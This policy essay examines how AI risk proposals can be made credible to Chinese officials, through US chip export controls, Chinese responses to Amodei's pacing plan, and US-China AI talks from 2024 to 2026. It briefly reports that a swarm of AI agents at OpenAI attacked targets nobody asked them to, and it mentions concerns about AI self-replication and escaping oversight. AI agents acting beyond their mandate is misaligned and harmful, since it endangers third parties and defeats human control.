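# Designing AI risk-reduction proposals that Chinese counterparts can trust

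## What makes an AI risk proposal credible to a Chinese counterpart?

Researchers, companies and governments in the West have proposed many ways to reduce the gravest risks of artificial intelligence, including limits on training the most powerful systems, shared safety tests and emergency hotlines between governments. Few would work without China, which leads the world in AI development alongside the United States. Chinese officials and newspapers often respond that such proposals are a way to hold China back. How well a proposal withstands this objection depends on what it would require, who makes it and what the proposer's government is doing at the time.

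### Risks, models and chips

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk of mass harm from AI through misuse, accident, military escalation or loss of human control. An example of misuse would be a terrorist group using an AI model to design a pathogen. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Most of the worry is about frontier models, which are at or near the highest general capability of their time.

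Training and running such models takes a great deal of compute, or processing power, which comes mainly from graphics processing units. The American firm Nvidia designs these chips, which engineers first created for video games, as the Straits Times explained in *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*. Compute is one of the few ingredients of AI that a government can count, tax or withhold, so people who want to slow dangerous AI and people who want to slow China both tend to propose controls on it.

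The United States has used that lever since October 2022 through export controls, which are government limits on selling chips, chipmaking tools or related services abroad. The first rules, which the Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), restricted sales to China of advanced computing chips, supercomputer components and equipment for making advanced chips. They also required Americans to get a licence before helping certain Chinese chip plants. A year later, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*, officials tightened the thresholds to catch chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just below them.

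US export policy has since loosened and then tightened again. The second Trump administration dropped the Biden administration's worldwide licensing rule of January 2025. In August 2025 it approved sales to China of a weakened Nvidia chip, the H20, in return for 15 percent of the proceeds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then moved the stronger H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. In November 2026 the administration tightened controls by targeting Chinese firms that rent American chips abroad. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know their advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a company headquartered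 in China access to more than a fixed amount of computing power.

### The containment reading

On the containment reading, a proposal is a means of slowing or weakening China, whatever its stated aim. Much of the evidence for this reading comes from Americans. The 2022 announcement of the chip controls justified them on military grounds, saying that China used the chips for weapons, military decision-making and surveillance. But within a week, the bureau that announced the controls told a public briefing that they reflected a wish to "maintain as large of a lead as possible", a phrase from the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, as the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022) reported. Another law firm, Covington (2022), told its clients that the rules were a "new approach to technology containment". The Congressional Research Service, which briefs US legislators, lists slowing China's development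 of competitive capabilities among the controls' aims. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an attempt to trap China in a "technological cul-de-sac". Caixin Global, a Chinese business outlet, understandably titled its chronology *Major U.S.-led Efforts to Limit China's Chip and AI Ambitions* (2025).

American politicians also talk of AI as a contest. In January 2026 a House committee held a hearing titled "Winning the AI Race Against the Chinese Communist Party" (Mayer Brown, 2026). In September President Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Castillo and Chan, 2026).

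Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, argued in an essay for slowing AI development worldwide and wrote that this "will require cooperation with China". In the same essay, he called for continued restrictions on sales of the best chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The state-run newspaper Global Times answered that the essay was "packed with containment provisions targeting China", as the Korea Times reported in *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). The newspaper had a point about the restrictions, since Amodei said openly that he wanted them to preserve an American lead.

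Chinese officials who make the containment charge may not all believe it, and it may not fit every proposal. If containment were the US government's only aim, it would not have approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, a figure Reuters took from licensing data released by a House committee. The charge can also serve as leverage. After the US approved H20 sales, Chinese authorities raised security concerns about the chip, and the Congressional Research Service suggested that they might be using those concerns to press for better chips. But some defenders of the export controls accept that they hold China back and think this is right. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarised the Biden administration's stated objectives as blunting China's military modernisation and maintaining US military leadership. The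 containment charge is partly correct, which is awkward for anyone who defends the controls on these grounds and also wants an agreement on AI risk.

### Who the counterparts are

Diplomats classify talks by who attends. Track I talks are between officials, Track II talks are only between non-officials, such as scientists, retired officials and think-tank scholars, and Track 1.5 talks include both groups. In China the boundary between officials and non-officials is less sharp than these labels suggest, because many scholars who attend Track II meetings work at institutions that regularly advise the government. A proposal may therefore reach several Chinese bodies that have different reasons to like or dislike it.

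The foreign ministry speaks for China on AI governance abroad. China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative supports discussing an international institution within the United Nations and insists that all countries should share in AI's benefits. The ministry also protests against export controls, and so treats them as connected to AI governance. It cares about China's standing and about having an equal voice.

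Domestic regulators have other concerns. The Cyberspace Administration of China requires companies to file certain algorithms with it and cares a lot about political content. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology wants a strong industry and writes standards for it. A linked think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), tests models for safety. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, often handles technical detail. The Ministry of Commerce oversees trade and China's own export controls, including those on rare earth magnets, so an agreement on chips would affect its work more directly than one on safety tests.

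University centres have more freedom to explore. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing has run a dialogue on AI with the Brookings Institution in Washington since 2019. Two of its researchers, Sun and Liu (2024), argued in *Getting Along in the Complex World of AI* for cooperation on AI risk, but also complained that the United States was pressing China through a technology alliance, a policy they thought would be hard to reverse in the short term. Western visitors who see such scholars as natural allies should expect to hear both opinions from the same person. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, publishes surveys of Chinese safety work that Western researchers rely on, and it can explain each side to the other without committing a ministry to anything.

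A Chinese company's signature is poor evidence of what a ministry will accept, because companies and the state can want different things. Companies want customers and compute. Lian Jye Su, a chief analyst at the research firm Omdia, told AFP that Chinese vendors were still training their models on cutting-edge Nvidia chips, according to the explainer in the Straits Times. But the White House adviser David Sacks said that China was "rejecting" Nvidia's H200, according to Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*. If Sacks was right, officials, presumably seeking self-reliance, were refusing chips that some Chinese firms would gladly buy. Companies and the state have also diverged on safety pledges. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, the Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed the companies' commitments, while the Chinese government stayed out of the intergovernmental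 statement, as Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) noted in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*.

### Aim, burden and compliance

A proposal has to overcome three separate doubts, which people tend to discuss together as a matter of trust. The counterpart must believe the proposal's stated aim (the aim test), find the burden acceptable (the burden test), and expect the other side to comply (the compliance test). A remedy for one doubt may not help with another.

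Suppose an American scientist proposes that the United States and China each hold their largest training runs at their present size. A Tsinghua scientist may be quite sure that the American fears loss of control, and may share that fear, but can still object that the freeze would lock in the American advantage in compute. Reassurance about motives will not answer this objection, because it concerns how the proposal divides the burden. A common ceiling might answer it, since whichever country was ahead would reach the limit first.

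The chip approvals of 2025 and 2026 are nearly the opposite case. They are not risk proposals, but they show that asking little of a recipient may achieve little when the recipient doubts the motive. Permission to buy the H20 required nothing of China, yet Chinese authorities responded with suspicion. This evidence is only suggestive, because bargaining or a preference for domestic chips could explain the response as well as distrust could.

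A proposal that both sides like can still fail if neither can check the other's compliance. In 2023 Chinese and Western scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a Track II series, called for "clear red lines" and the immediate shutdown of any AI system that crossed them. They wanted developers to show regulators that their systems would not do so. The scientists shared an aim, and the duty was the same for everyone, but Chinese and American officials would each have to rely on the word of the other country's regulators that its laboratories had passed.

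Each government can point to reasons to doubt the other. In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security complained that some host governments prevented its officers from checking where American goods had ended up, and in December 2026 Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang told a Senate committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing his company's chips. Chinese officials watched the second Trump administration restrict the H20 chip and then approve its sale, both in 2025. The November 2026 rule came out on the day President Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping for the third time that year, as ETV Bharat reported in *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). A day later the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called such practices economic coercion and said they ran counter to the two sides' "common understandings", according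 to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). He was complaining that the United States does not keep its agreements. Only costly signals can answer that complaint, meaning actions that a sender with hostile aims would lose too much by taking.

### What the two sides already say about AI risk

A proposal can pass the aim test only if Chinese experts believe the risks are real. Two studies of published documents suggest that they do, though both have limits that matter here.

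In April 2024, Siddiqui and colleagues collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents. These were laws, standards, draft laws written by scholars, company white papers and technical reports on models. Researchers fluent in both languages read them line by line and extracted every passage about a type of risk or a way of governing it, 430 in total. Two authors then graded how far the two countries agreed on each topic. "Strong" meant that most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" that it overlapped but had clear differences, and "weak" that most of it reflected different understandings.

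| Overlap found by Siddiqui and colleagues | Risks | Ways of governing |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Limited transparency to users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; convening interested parties |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias; lack of interpretability; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | External audits; licensing and registration; watermarking; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
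| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; information disclosure; input controls; liability; pilots and testbeds |

The two sides agreed most on ordinary product quality. On dangerous capabilities, the category closest to catastrophic risk, they often used similar words for different things. In American documents, the question was whether a model would make it easier to build a chemical or biological weapon than without AI. CAICT's benchmark listed hazardous chemicals as a type of illegal content, beside gambling and pornography. TC260 mentioned chemical and biological weapons in one version of a safety standard but removed the mention in a later draft. There was some Chinese concern about self-replication and escape from human oversight, but American documents discussed these far more.

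The weak score for input controls matters for the burden test because the category covers restrictions on the sale or use of data and computing power, which the United States already applies to China. The authors did not analyse the weak topics in detail, so it is unclear whether export controls caused the disagreement. But Chinese experts do not seem to object to using compute to decide which models to regulate. In draft laws, Chinese scholars contemplate registration or licensing for models above a capability or compute threshold, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Chinese counterparts may therefore be more likely to accept a duty to report large training runs than a duty to forgo the chips.

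The overlap the study found warrants some caution because most of the American quotations came from the executive branch, many of them from Biden's order, which the Trump administration has since rescinded. The study also settled coding disagreements through discussion and calculated no formal measure of coding consistency. It deliberately excluded international declarations to see what each country tells its own people. That makes the overlap more persuasive, since nobody wrote these texts to please a foreign audience.

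Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, looked for the most alarming statements. They searched in Chinese for terms such as "artificial general intelligence", "existential risk" and "alignment", and prioritized officials and scholars who advise them. They found a paper in which Peking University scientists argued that an intelligence explosion, a runaway process of AI improvement, would by default end in catastrophe. Ya-Qin Zhang, who directs an AI institute at Tsinghua, compared AI to nuclear technology. TC260 told AI providers in one document to be cautious with any model that could deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself.

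These quotations show that such fears exist in respectable Chinese circles, but not how common they are. Wasil and Durgin collected only statements that acknowledged extreme risks, did not try to be systematic, and attributed the existential worries to an "influential minority" of scholars. Their material on cooperation is less encouraging. The Chinese texts included calls for equal access to AI and a role for every country. The American ones included a bill to coordinate standards with "like-minded" countries and plans for a network of government AI safety institutes that China did not then belong to. A Chinese reader could accept everything the Americans said about the danger and still conclude that they meant to deal with it without China.

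By September 2026, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security and a much more senior figure, had joined the Chinese side of this list. He called for China to speed up its system for preventing and managing AI security risks. He warned that AI in the hands of "hostile forces" could threaten China's political and ideological security and its critical infrastructure, and he accused "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hinder other countries' innovation. Chen and an American safety researcher could agree that advanced AI is a grave danger but disagree about whether the United States is part of that danger.

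## Which features of a proposal are read as containment?

Amodei's essay is a useful case for studying what makes Chinese readers see a proposal as containment. It combined a plan to slow AI with a plan to keep China behind, and Chinese officials and commentators responded within two days.

### Two plans in one essay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei gave two reasons for slowing AI development. AI had begun to help build its successors, and he thought this could advance faster than people's ability to control it. A swarm of AI agents at OpenAI had also attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He wanted companies to take longer to make each model safe, not to stop training models, and thought even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger.

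His plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would let outside evaluators work inside it, with the same access as an employee, to check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible". According to Infobae's *CEO de Anthropic culpó a China de ser el “dilema más difícil* (2026), this last step was meant to limit military uses of biology and the ability of AI systems to improve themselves.

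The clauses about China were more specific. Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei asked Washington to deny China powerful chips and chipmaking machines, act against smugglers, and block China's remote use of data centres abroad. He also wanted to prevent "unauthorized distillation by companies in authoritarian countries", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one, which can save a developer much of the cost of catching up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* also lists better protection against model theft. Amodei wrote that democracies should keep a lead "as large as possible".

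That lead connects the two plans. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) summarises Amodei's argument that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. With a nine-month lead, American companies could spend nine months on safety without falling behind. Anything that widened the lead, including chip controls, would give them more time, so the controls are a safety measure within Amodei's argument. To a Chinese reader, the same reasoning means that the plan works better the further China falls behind.

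### What the Chinese replies attacked

Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered in general terms. He said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance and that all parties should work together, The Korea Times reported. Guo was criticizing Amodei's tone, which left the ministry free to discuss any of Amodei's measures later.

ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026) reports that the Global Times editorial objected to three measures: the ban on selling chips and chipmaking machines, action against distillation, and tighter security to stop the theft of model weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. The editorial also accused Amodei of wanting to choke off Chinese development first and negotiate a slowdown later, once the gap had grown. NDTV's *Chinese Media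 Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"* quotes passages in which the newspaper said that he meant to "exclude China from the global AI governance system", and that excluding China would itself raise the risk of loss of control.

In a separate report, the newspaper quoted several Chinese experts. According to Stan, Xiang Ligang, a commentator on telecoms and technology policy, said that Amodei accepted the need for Chinese cooperation while advocating restrictions to slow China down. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's AI governance institute, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. The People's Daily version of the report, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), put the commercial motive in its headline.

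| Clause in Amodei's essay | Who would bear the cost | Reported Chinese response |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside companies | Every frontier company | Not among the measures the editorial listed |
| Coordination among companies in democracies | Those companies | Possibly the target of the complaint about excluding China |
| Coordination with authoritarian governments | Both sides | Xiang called it inconsistent with the restrictions |
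| No sales of powerful chips or chipmaking tools | China | The editorial attacked it |
| Action against distillation | Chinese developers | The editorial attacked it |
| Action against remote data-centre access | Chinese developers | Not on the editorial's list, though Xiang objected to limits on computing power |
| Protection of model weights | American companies, and anyone hoping to copy their models | The editorial attacked it |
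| A slowdown no larger than the US lead | American companies | The editorial attacked the wish to widen the gap |

The critics mostly attacked the clauses under which China would lose something. They reportedly did not criticize the evaluators, but this is weak evidence that they approved of them. Amodei was offering to let evaluators into his own company, and a Chinese newspaper had no reason to object to that. It might have objected if he had proposed sending American evaluators into DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers.

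The attack on weight security is more surprising, since weight security means American companies protecting their own property. People who worry about terrorists want this whatever they think of China, because a stolen model may lack its developer's safeguards. The editorial probably objected because Amodei had presented weight security alongside measures aimed at China. The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, has a similar concern. In his essay, posted the same day as the editorial, he complained that foreign spy agencies were using AI to harvest trade secrets and critical national data. Chinese officials would find it harder to object to a requirement that all developers protect their weights from all thieves.

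### The employees' letter

Before Amodei's essay called for pacing the frontier, AI company employees had done so in a July 2026 letter called "Pacing the Frontier", to which his essay linked. Pacing here means controlling when developers may build AI above a given level of capability. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* notes that the letter called for doing this internationally. The employees therefore asked from the outset for international pacing, while Amodei put it last and expressed doubts about whether it was possible.

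Even if Chinese scholars had warmly welcomed the letter, it would be hard to tell whether the international request was the reason, because the letter and the essay differed in other ways. The letter was signed by staff, while Amodei runs a company that competes with Chinese developers. His essay also came out days after the FBI and two other US agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation. China's commerce ministry had already called that accusation groundless and charged the United States with seeking a monopoly in AI.

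Amodei's earlier statements also gave Chinese readers who knew of them reason to suspect his next proposal before reading it. In January he had compared selling advanced chips to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). In an earlier essay, which 404 Media quoted, he had written that export controls would largely determine whether the world became "unipolar or bipolar", and that in a unipolar world the United States and its allies might take a long-lasting lead.

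The two documents show that someone who wants to pace AI can choose where to put China in the plan. The replies to the essay show which clauses Chinese critics quoted against it, but not whether those critics would have accepted the essay without them. To find out, a researcher would have to show comparable groups of Chinese experts versions of the same proposal that differ in one clause. Amodei's November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), does not provide this test because it keeps the clause that matters most. It restates his third step as coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls".

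### Four triggers

With that caution, the replies suggest four features that provoke the containment reading:

- The proposal aims to keep one side ahead.
- It restricts only one side.
- It names China as the danger.
- Its sponsors write the rules before they invite China.

The wish to stay ahead is the hardest of these features to remove, because changing a proposal's wording doesn't change its aim. Amodei could have deleted the words "as large as possible", but his company, Anthropic, had already argued in a May 2026 paper on global AI leadership that the United States and its allies could "lock in a 12-24 month lead". Anyone who read that paper would reasonably assume that the aim was unchanged.

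One-sided restrictions raise the question of who bears the burden. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, an American think tank, asked what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if the United States was also restricting China's access to frontier compute, according to The Korea Times. In his essay, Amodei tells Americans that the restrictions buy time, but he has much less to offer a Chinese official who asks what China would get.

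A proposal that names China as the danger can offend through its claim as well as its wording. Amodei wrote that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would "run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing", alignment being the work of making AI systems do what people intend. The claim is odd in an essay prompted partly by an accident at OpenAI, and a Chinese scientist could easily answer it. Amodei could have made the same point about risk by saying that a careless developer anywhere endangers everyone.

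The order of the steps had a practical justification, since companies that share a legal system are easier to bind than rival governments. Amodei thought even these companies would need government help to coordinate, and he said the steps need not happen strictly in order. But a Chinese official who joined at the third step might well find that Americans and their allies had already settled the standards, and that the negotiation was over whether to accept them.

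A proposal's author could easily stop naming China or invite Chinese experts earlier. Giving up a lead or accepting equal restrictions would be much harder, so those changes would be stronger evidence of intent. It would also be harder to win support for them at home. President Trump called efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) took Trump's side and made the opposite accusation to the one in the Global Times. The clauses that angered Beijing may have been included partly to reassure Americans, although they did not reassure everyone.

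Even a proposal that restrains only American companies can be read as containment. AI Futures Project favours starting with limits inside the United States, partly because they would also slow China, whose companies would have less capable American models to draw on. That reasoning may reassure an American senator, but a Chinese official could quote it as proof that the safety argument was a cover for holding China back.

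### Is the charge sincere or tactical?

Some people will think it naive to try to avoid the containment charge through careful drafting. If Chinese officials use the charge to extract concessions or avoid obligations, they will find a way to make it against any text.

Some evidence supports this. ABC Color observed that Beijing responds in much the same way when foreigners criticise its military spending, saying that China threatens nobody and that Washington wants to hold it back. The timing also suited bargaining, since Trump and Xi were due to meet on 24 September with AI, tariffs and rare earths under discussion. The complaint about model-weight security looks like an attempt to lengthen the list of grievances, because China has no obvious right to expect American laboratories to leave their weights poorly secured.

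On the other hand, people with no part in Beijing's bargaining also read the essay as containment. The American journalist Alex Shultz accused Amodei of "agitating for an AI Cold War" and pointed out, in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (2026), that Amodei had told CBS News he had "a hawkish position on China". A Chinese official can sincerely draw the same conclusion from Amodei's own words.

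Chen Yixin's essay makes it more plausible that the containment charge is sincere. Chen cited the capabilities of technology from companies like Anthropic and OpenAI, and warned that "certain nations and organizations" could now find software vulnerabilities on a large scale and carry out complex hacking. A security minister who believes that has good reason to fear a growing American lead, much as American officials fear a Chinese one. But the essay was public, and a government that wanted to use the containment charge as leverage would gladly publish such warnings. The essay is better evidence that Chinese leaders take AI danger seriously than that they believe every accusation they make about American motives.

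Better evidence would come from how Chinese officials respond when a proposal's sponsors drop a clause those officials have attacked. Their objections should narrow if the complaint was sincere, but they should raise new ones if it was a tactic. Their internal writing would also help, since a complaint that appears only in statements to foreigners is more likely to be a tactic, as is one that fades when Washington makes concessions on tariffs. A complaint is more likely to be sincere if officials give something up over it, such as access to chips they refuse to buy, though a push for self-reliance could also explain that refusal.

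The one small piece of evidence of this kind came later in September, when the White House took steps with China to establish a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei applauded this in his sequel. A hotline need not preserve anyone's lead or single out one country, and Chinese officials were willing to pursue it even though they had just denounced an American slowdown plan. Their willingness fits an objection to particular features better than a blanket refusal, although they may also have agreed because they liked the terms.

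The same official may both believe the charge of containment and exploit it. Removing a feature that prompts the charge can help in either case. If the belief is sincere, this removes a real obstacle. When the charge is tactical, it takes away the best supporting quotation, which may influence undecided Chinese scientists and companies, but it will not produce an agreement with a government that has decided against one.

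### The security case for the China clauses

Some defenders of the clauses would keep them even if every Chinese complaint were sincere. Chhabra (2025) told the US Senate that American military, intelligence and economic leadership might depend on winning the AI frontier. He said China was investing heavily in energy, talent and compute, and meaningfully lagged only in compute. If he was right, selling China the best chips would remove its main handicap. Amodei warned in his essay that if China led in AI, it could use AI-driven drones to dominate democracies militarily.

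Defenders also argue that a lead helps diplomacy. Anthropic claimed that a lead of one to two years would strengthen efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety. A related argument is that China will agree to a joint slowdown only if it expects to lose the race otherwise. On this view, the United States should give up its controls only as part of a treaty, as countries do with weapons.

This is a serious argument, but it does not support the clauses as Amodei wrote them. Controls are a bargaining chip only if China can do something to get them lifted. A plan to build the largest possible lead and then keep the export controls in place gives China no way to do that. A government that wanted leverage could offer China a joint framework first and say which controls it would lift if China joined and complied. Chinese officials might still call this coercion, but they would know what they had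 to do to end it.

Others doubt that the lead would bring the security its defenders expect. Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he asks what the lead would be in, since a better model does not produce drones without factories, minerals, energy and trained engineers. He also warns that an overwhelming American lead could make Beijing think its time to act was running out, and cites a 2025 FP Analytics report on the possibility that China would move against Taiwan before the advantage became permanent. The ChinAI newsletter's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses Anthropic of resting its case on unquestioned beliefs. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, competition between the two countries has already impeded an international framework for safe AI.

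None of these critics shows that the military danger is imaginary, and a government may reasonably prefer a lead to an agreement.

How much the China clauses harm the safety plan depends on the size of the American lead. *America First* claims that only the United States can produce a frontier model and asks whether it could therefore set the pace of AI alone. But The Korea Times reported that Chinese models are, by some measures, just as capable as American ones. If the lead is large, American companies can slow down for a while without China's consent, and the clauses do little immediate harm. If it is small, they will need that consent almost at once, and a proposal that offends China will fail when it is most needed.

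## What have the two governments agreed on AI risk?

The American and Chinese governments have publicly agreed on three things about AI risk. In 2024, they agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2026, they agreed that officials from both countries should meet to discuss AI and that each government should have a way to contact the other about AI incidents. American officials also describe an agreement on military AI, but neither government has published one.

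### Geneva, May 2024

The first talks on AI between the US and Chinese governments took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, after President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to them in San Francisco the previous November. The two governments sent different kinds of officials, according to Project Syndicate's *Managing the Sino-American AI Race*, an analysis from that summer. Two technology policy officials, Tarun Chhabra and the State Department's Seth Center, led the American delegation. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese delegation, with support from the bodies that regulate AI. The Americans wanted to talk about AI, while the Chinese saw the meeting mainly as part of managing relations with the United States.

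The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and wanted to keep discussing risks. The Chinese wanted the United Nations to have a central role in AI governance and objected to the export controls on chips. They resisted American attempts to treat those controls as a separate matter. Project Syndicate reported that many Chinese experts saw the American strategy as disingenuous, or as a way to keep China in second place. To them the risks seemed abstract or distant, while the controls were already hurting Chinese companies. As far as is publicly known, the Americans had not proposed any limit on Chinese AI, and the suspicion of containment arose from their refusal to discuss export controls.

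The meeting produced no joint statement, shared project or rules, and each government published its own account. The Americans called the talks "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The newsletter called it meaningful that the two sides could sit down calmly when relations were so tense. But the next round did not take place until September 2026.

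### Lima, November 2024

Six months after Geneva, Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Lima. The White House announced that they had affirmed the "need to maintain human control over decisions regarding the use of nuclear weapons". According to Geopolitechs, this was the first time the two countries' leaders had formally confirmed that AI should not decide on a nuclear strike by itself.

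The commitment is one sentence long and does not define human control. On a literal reading, a president who ordered a strike because an AI system had warned of incoming missiles would still have made the decision. The commitment also provides no way to check either country's command system and does not cover conventional weapons. However, it appears to be the only limit on a use of AI that the two governments have agreed to in a published text.

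The two governments did not reach another agreement on AI until eighteen months after the Lima statement and two years after the Geneva talks. Many people expected President Trump to restart the talks when he returned to office in January 2025, but his administration was lukewarm, and negotiations about AI centred on chips and computing power.

### Beijing, May 2026

By the time Trump visited Xi in Beijing in May 2026, AI models had become much more capable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Anthropic's Mythos model had been a "step function jump" and that he expected similar jumps from OpenAI and Google. He wanted the two countries to agree on a protocol of best practices for keeping such models away from non-state actors, which would include terrorists and criminals. This request was narrower than the one the Americans had made in Geneva, and it did not accuse China of anything.

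On 19 May the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue on AI. He gave a more general reason for it than Bessent had, saying that China and the United States, as two major AI powers, should work together on developing and governing the technology. By then Bessent had described the dialogue on television, but the White House had not formally announced it.

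Trump had been less definite. When asked on Fox News whether the two countries might agree on guardrails, he said they could, but that it was hard "when we are competing with each other". A Chinese official who heard both interviews could not have been sure how much the Americans wanted.

### Washington, September 2026

The dialogue began in September, a few days before Xi's state visit to Washington. China's commerce ministry said it was part of the two countries' eighth round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng chaired it, the Taiwanese outlet UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Responsibility for the talks had therefore moved from diplomats and security officials to trade negotiators. This may suit China, which had refused in Geneva to treat AI risk separately from its other disputes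 with Washington. It also means that a trade dispute could hold up the AI talks.

At the end of the visit, the two governments confirmed that they would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). They published separate statements instead of a joint one. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, described the Chinese text as a single page and light on details. The two governments also used different names for the talks, which the White House called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

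Two days later, Guo said that China was willing to keep communicating with the United States through the dialogue, but he repeated that the United Nations should be central to AI governance, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). China had made the same request in Geneva, and it did not drop the request when it accepted a two-country forum.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that the two sides would exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This went further than the commitments reported in September. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

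### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the APEC summit in Shenzhen and three days after the United States tightened its chip rules. The Chinese account of the meeting contains one sentence on AI risk. According to Global Times (2026), which drew on Xinhua, Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The account presents this as Xi's view, not as an agreement between the presidents. According to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), they did agree to draw up an action plan for "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase that covers the whole relationship.

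The following day, two Americans described larger results. Trump, who had rejected restrictions on AI for months, told reporters at the White House that "we're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He did not explain what the guardrails would be, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply, as NPR reported in KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). In Shenzhen that week, he had also said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA. The two positions are compatible, because limits that two countries set for themselves are not global regulation, but together they suggest that Trump did not have very strict guardrails in mind.

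Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had reached an agreement on military AI, but he gave two versions of it in the same interview, according to Reuters' report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In one version, "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first would cover a drone that picks its own target. An army could satisfy the second by having a general approve an attack and then letting software choose the individual targets. Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* also asked whether a commander could simply approve the whole operation or would have to confirm every strike. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work or be monitored, according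 to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

VOA reported that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. The Chinese foreign ministry's text does not mention any specific limits on military systems. Bessent may have understood Xi's general remark about human control as a commitment about armed forces. Xi may also have agreed to more than his officials were ready to publish, or Bessent may have exaggerated. The public record does not show which happened.

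China is willing to address military AI in writing. On 25 November, six days after the Shenzhen meeting, its foreign minister and his Dutch counterpart issued a statement supporting stronger multilateral governance of military AI, according to UDN's *中荷外長會晤 雙方認可有必要開展人工智慧國際合作*. They did so even though the Netherlands, under American pressure, also keeps its most advanced chipmaking machines from China. But the statement only backs a process in which the United Nations has a role. It does not require armies to keep a human in charge, the requirement Bessent said Xi had accepted.

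Until a text appears, anyone designing a proposal should treat the military agreement as a topic the leaders may be willing to negotiate, and should not present it to Chinese counterparts as something their president has already promised.

### After Shenzhen

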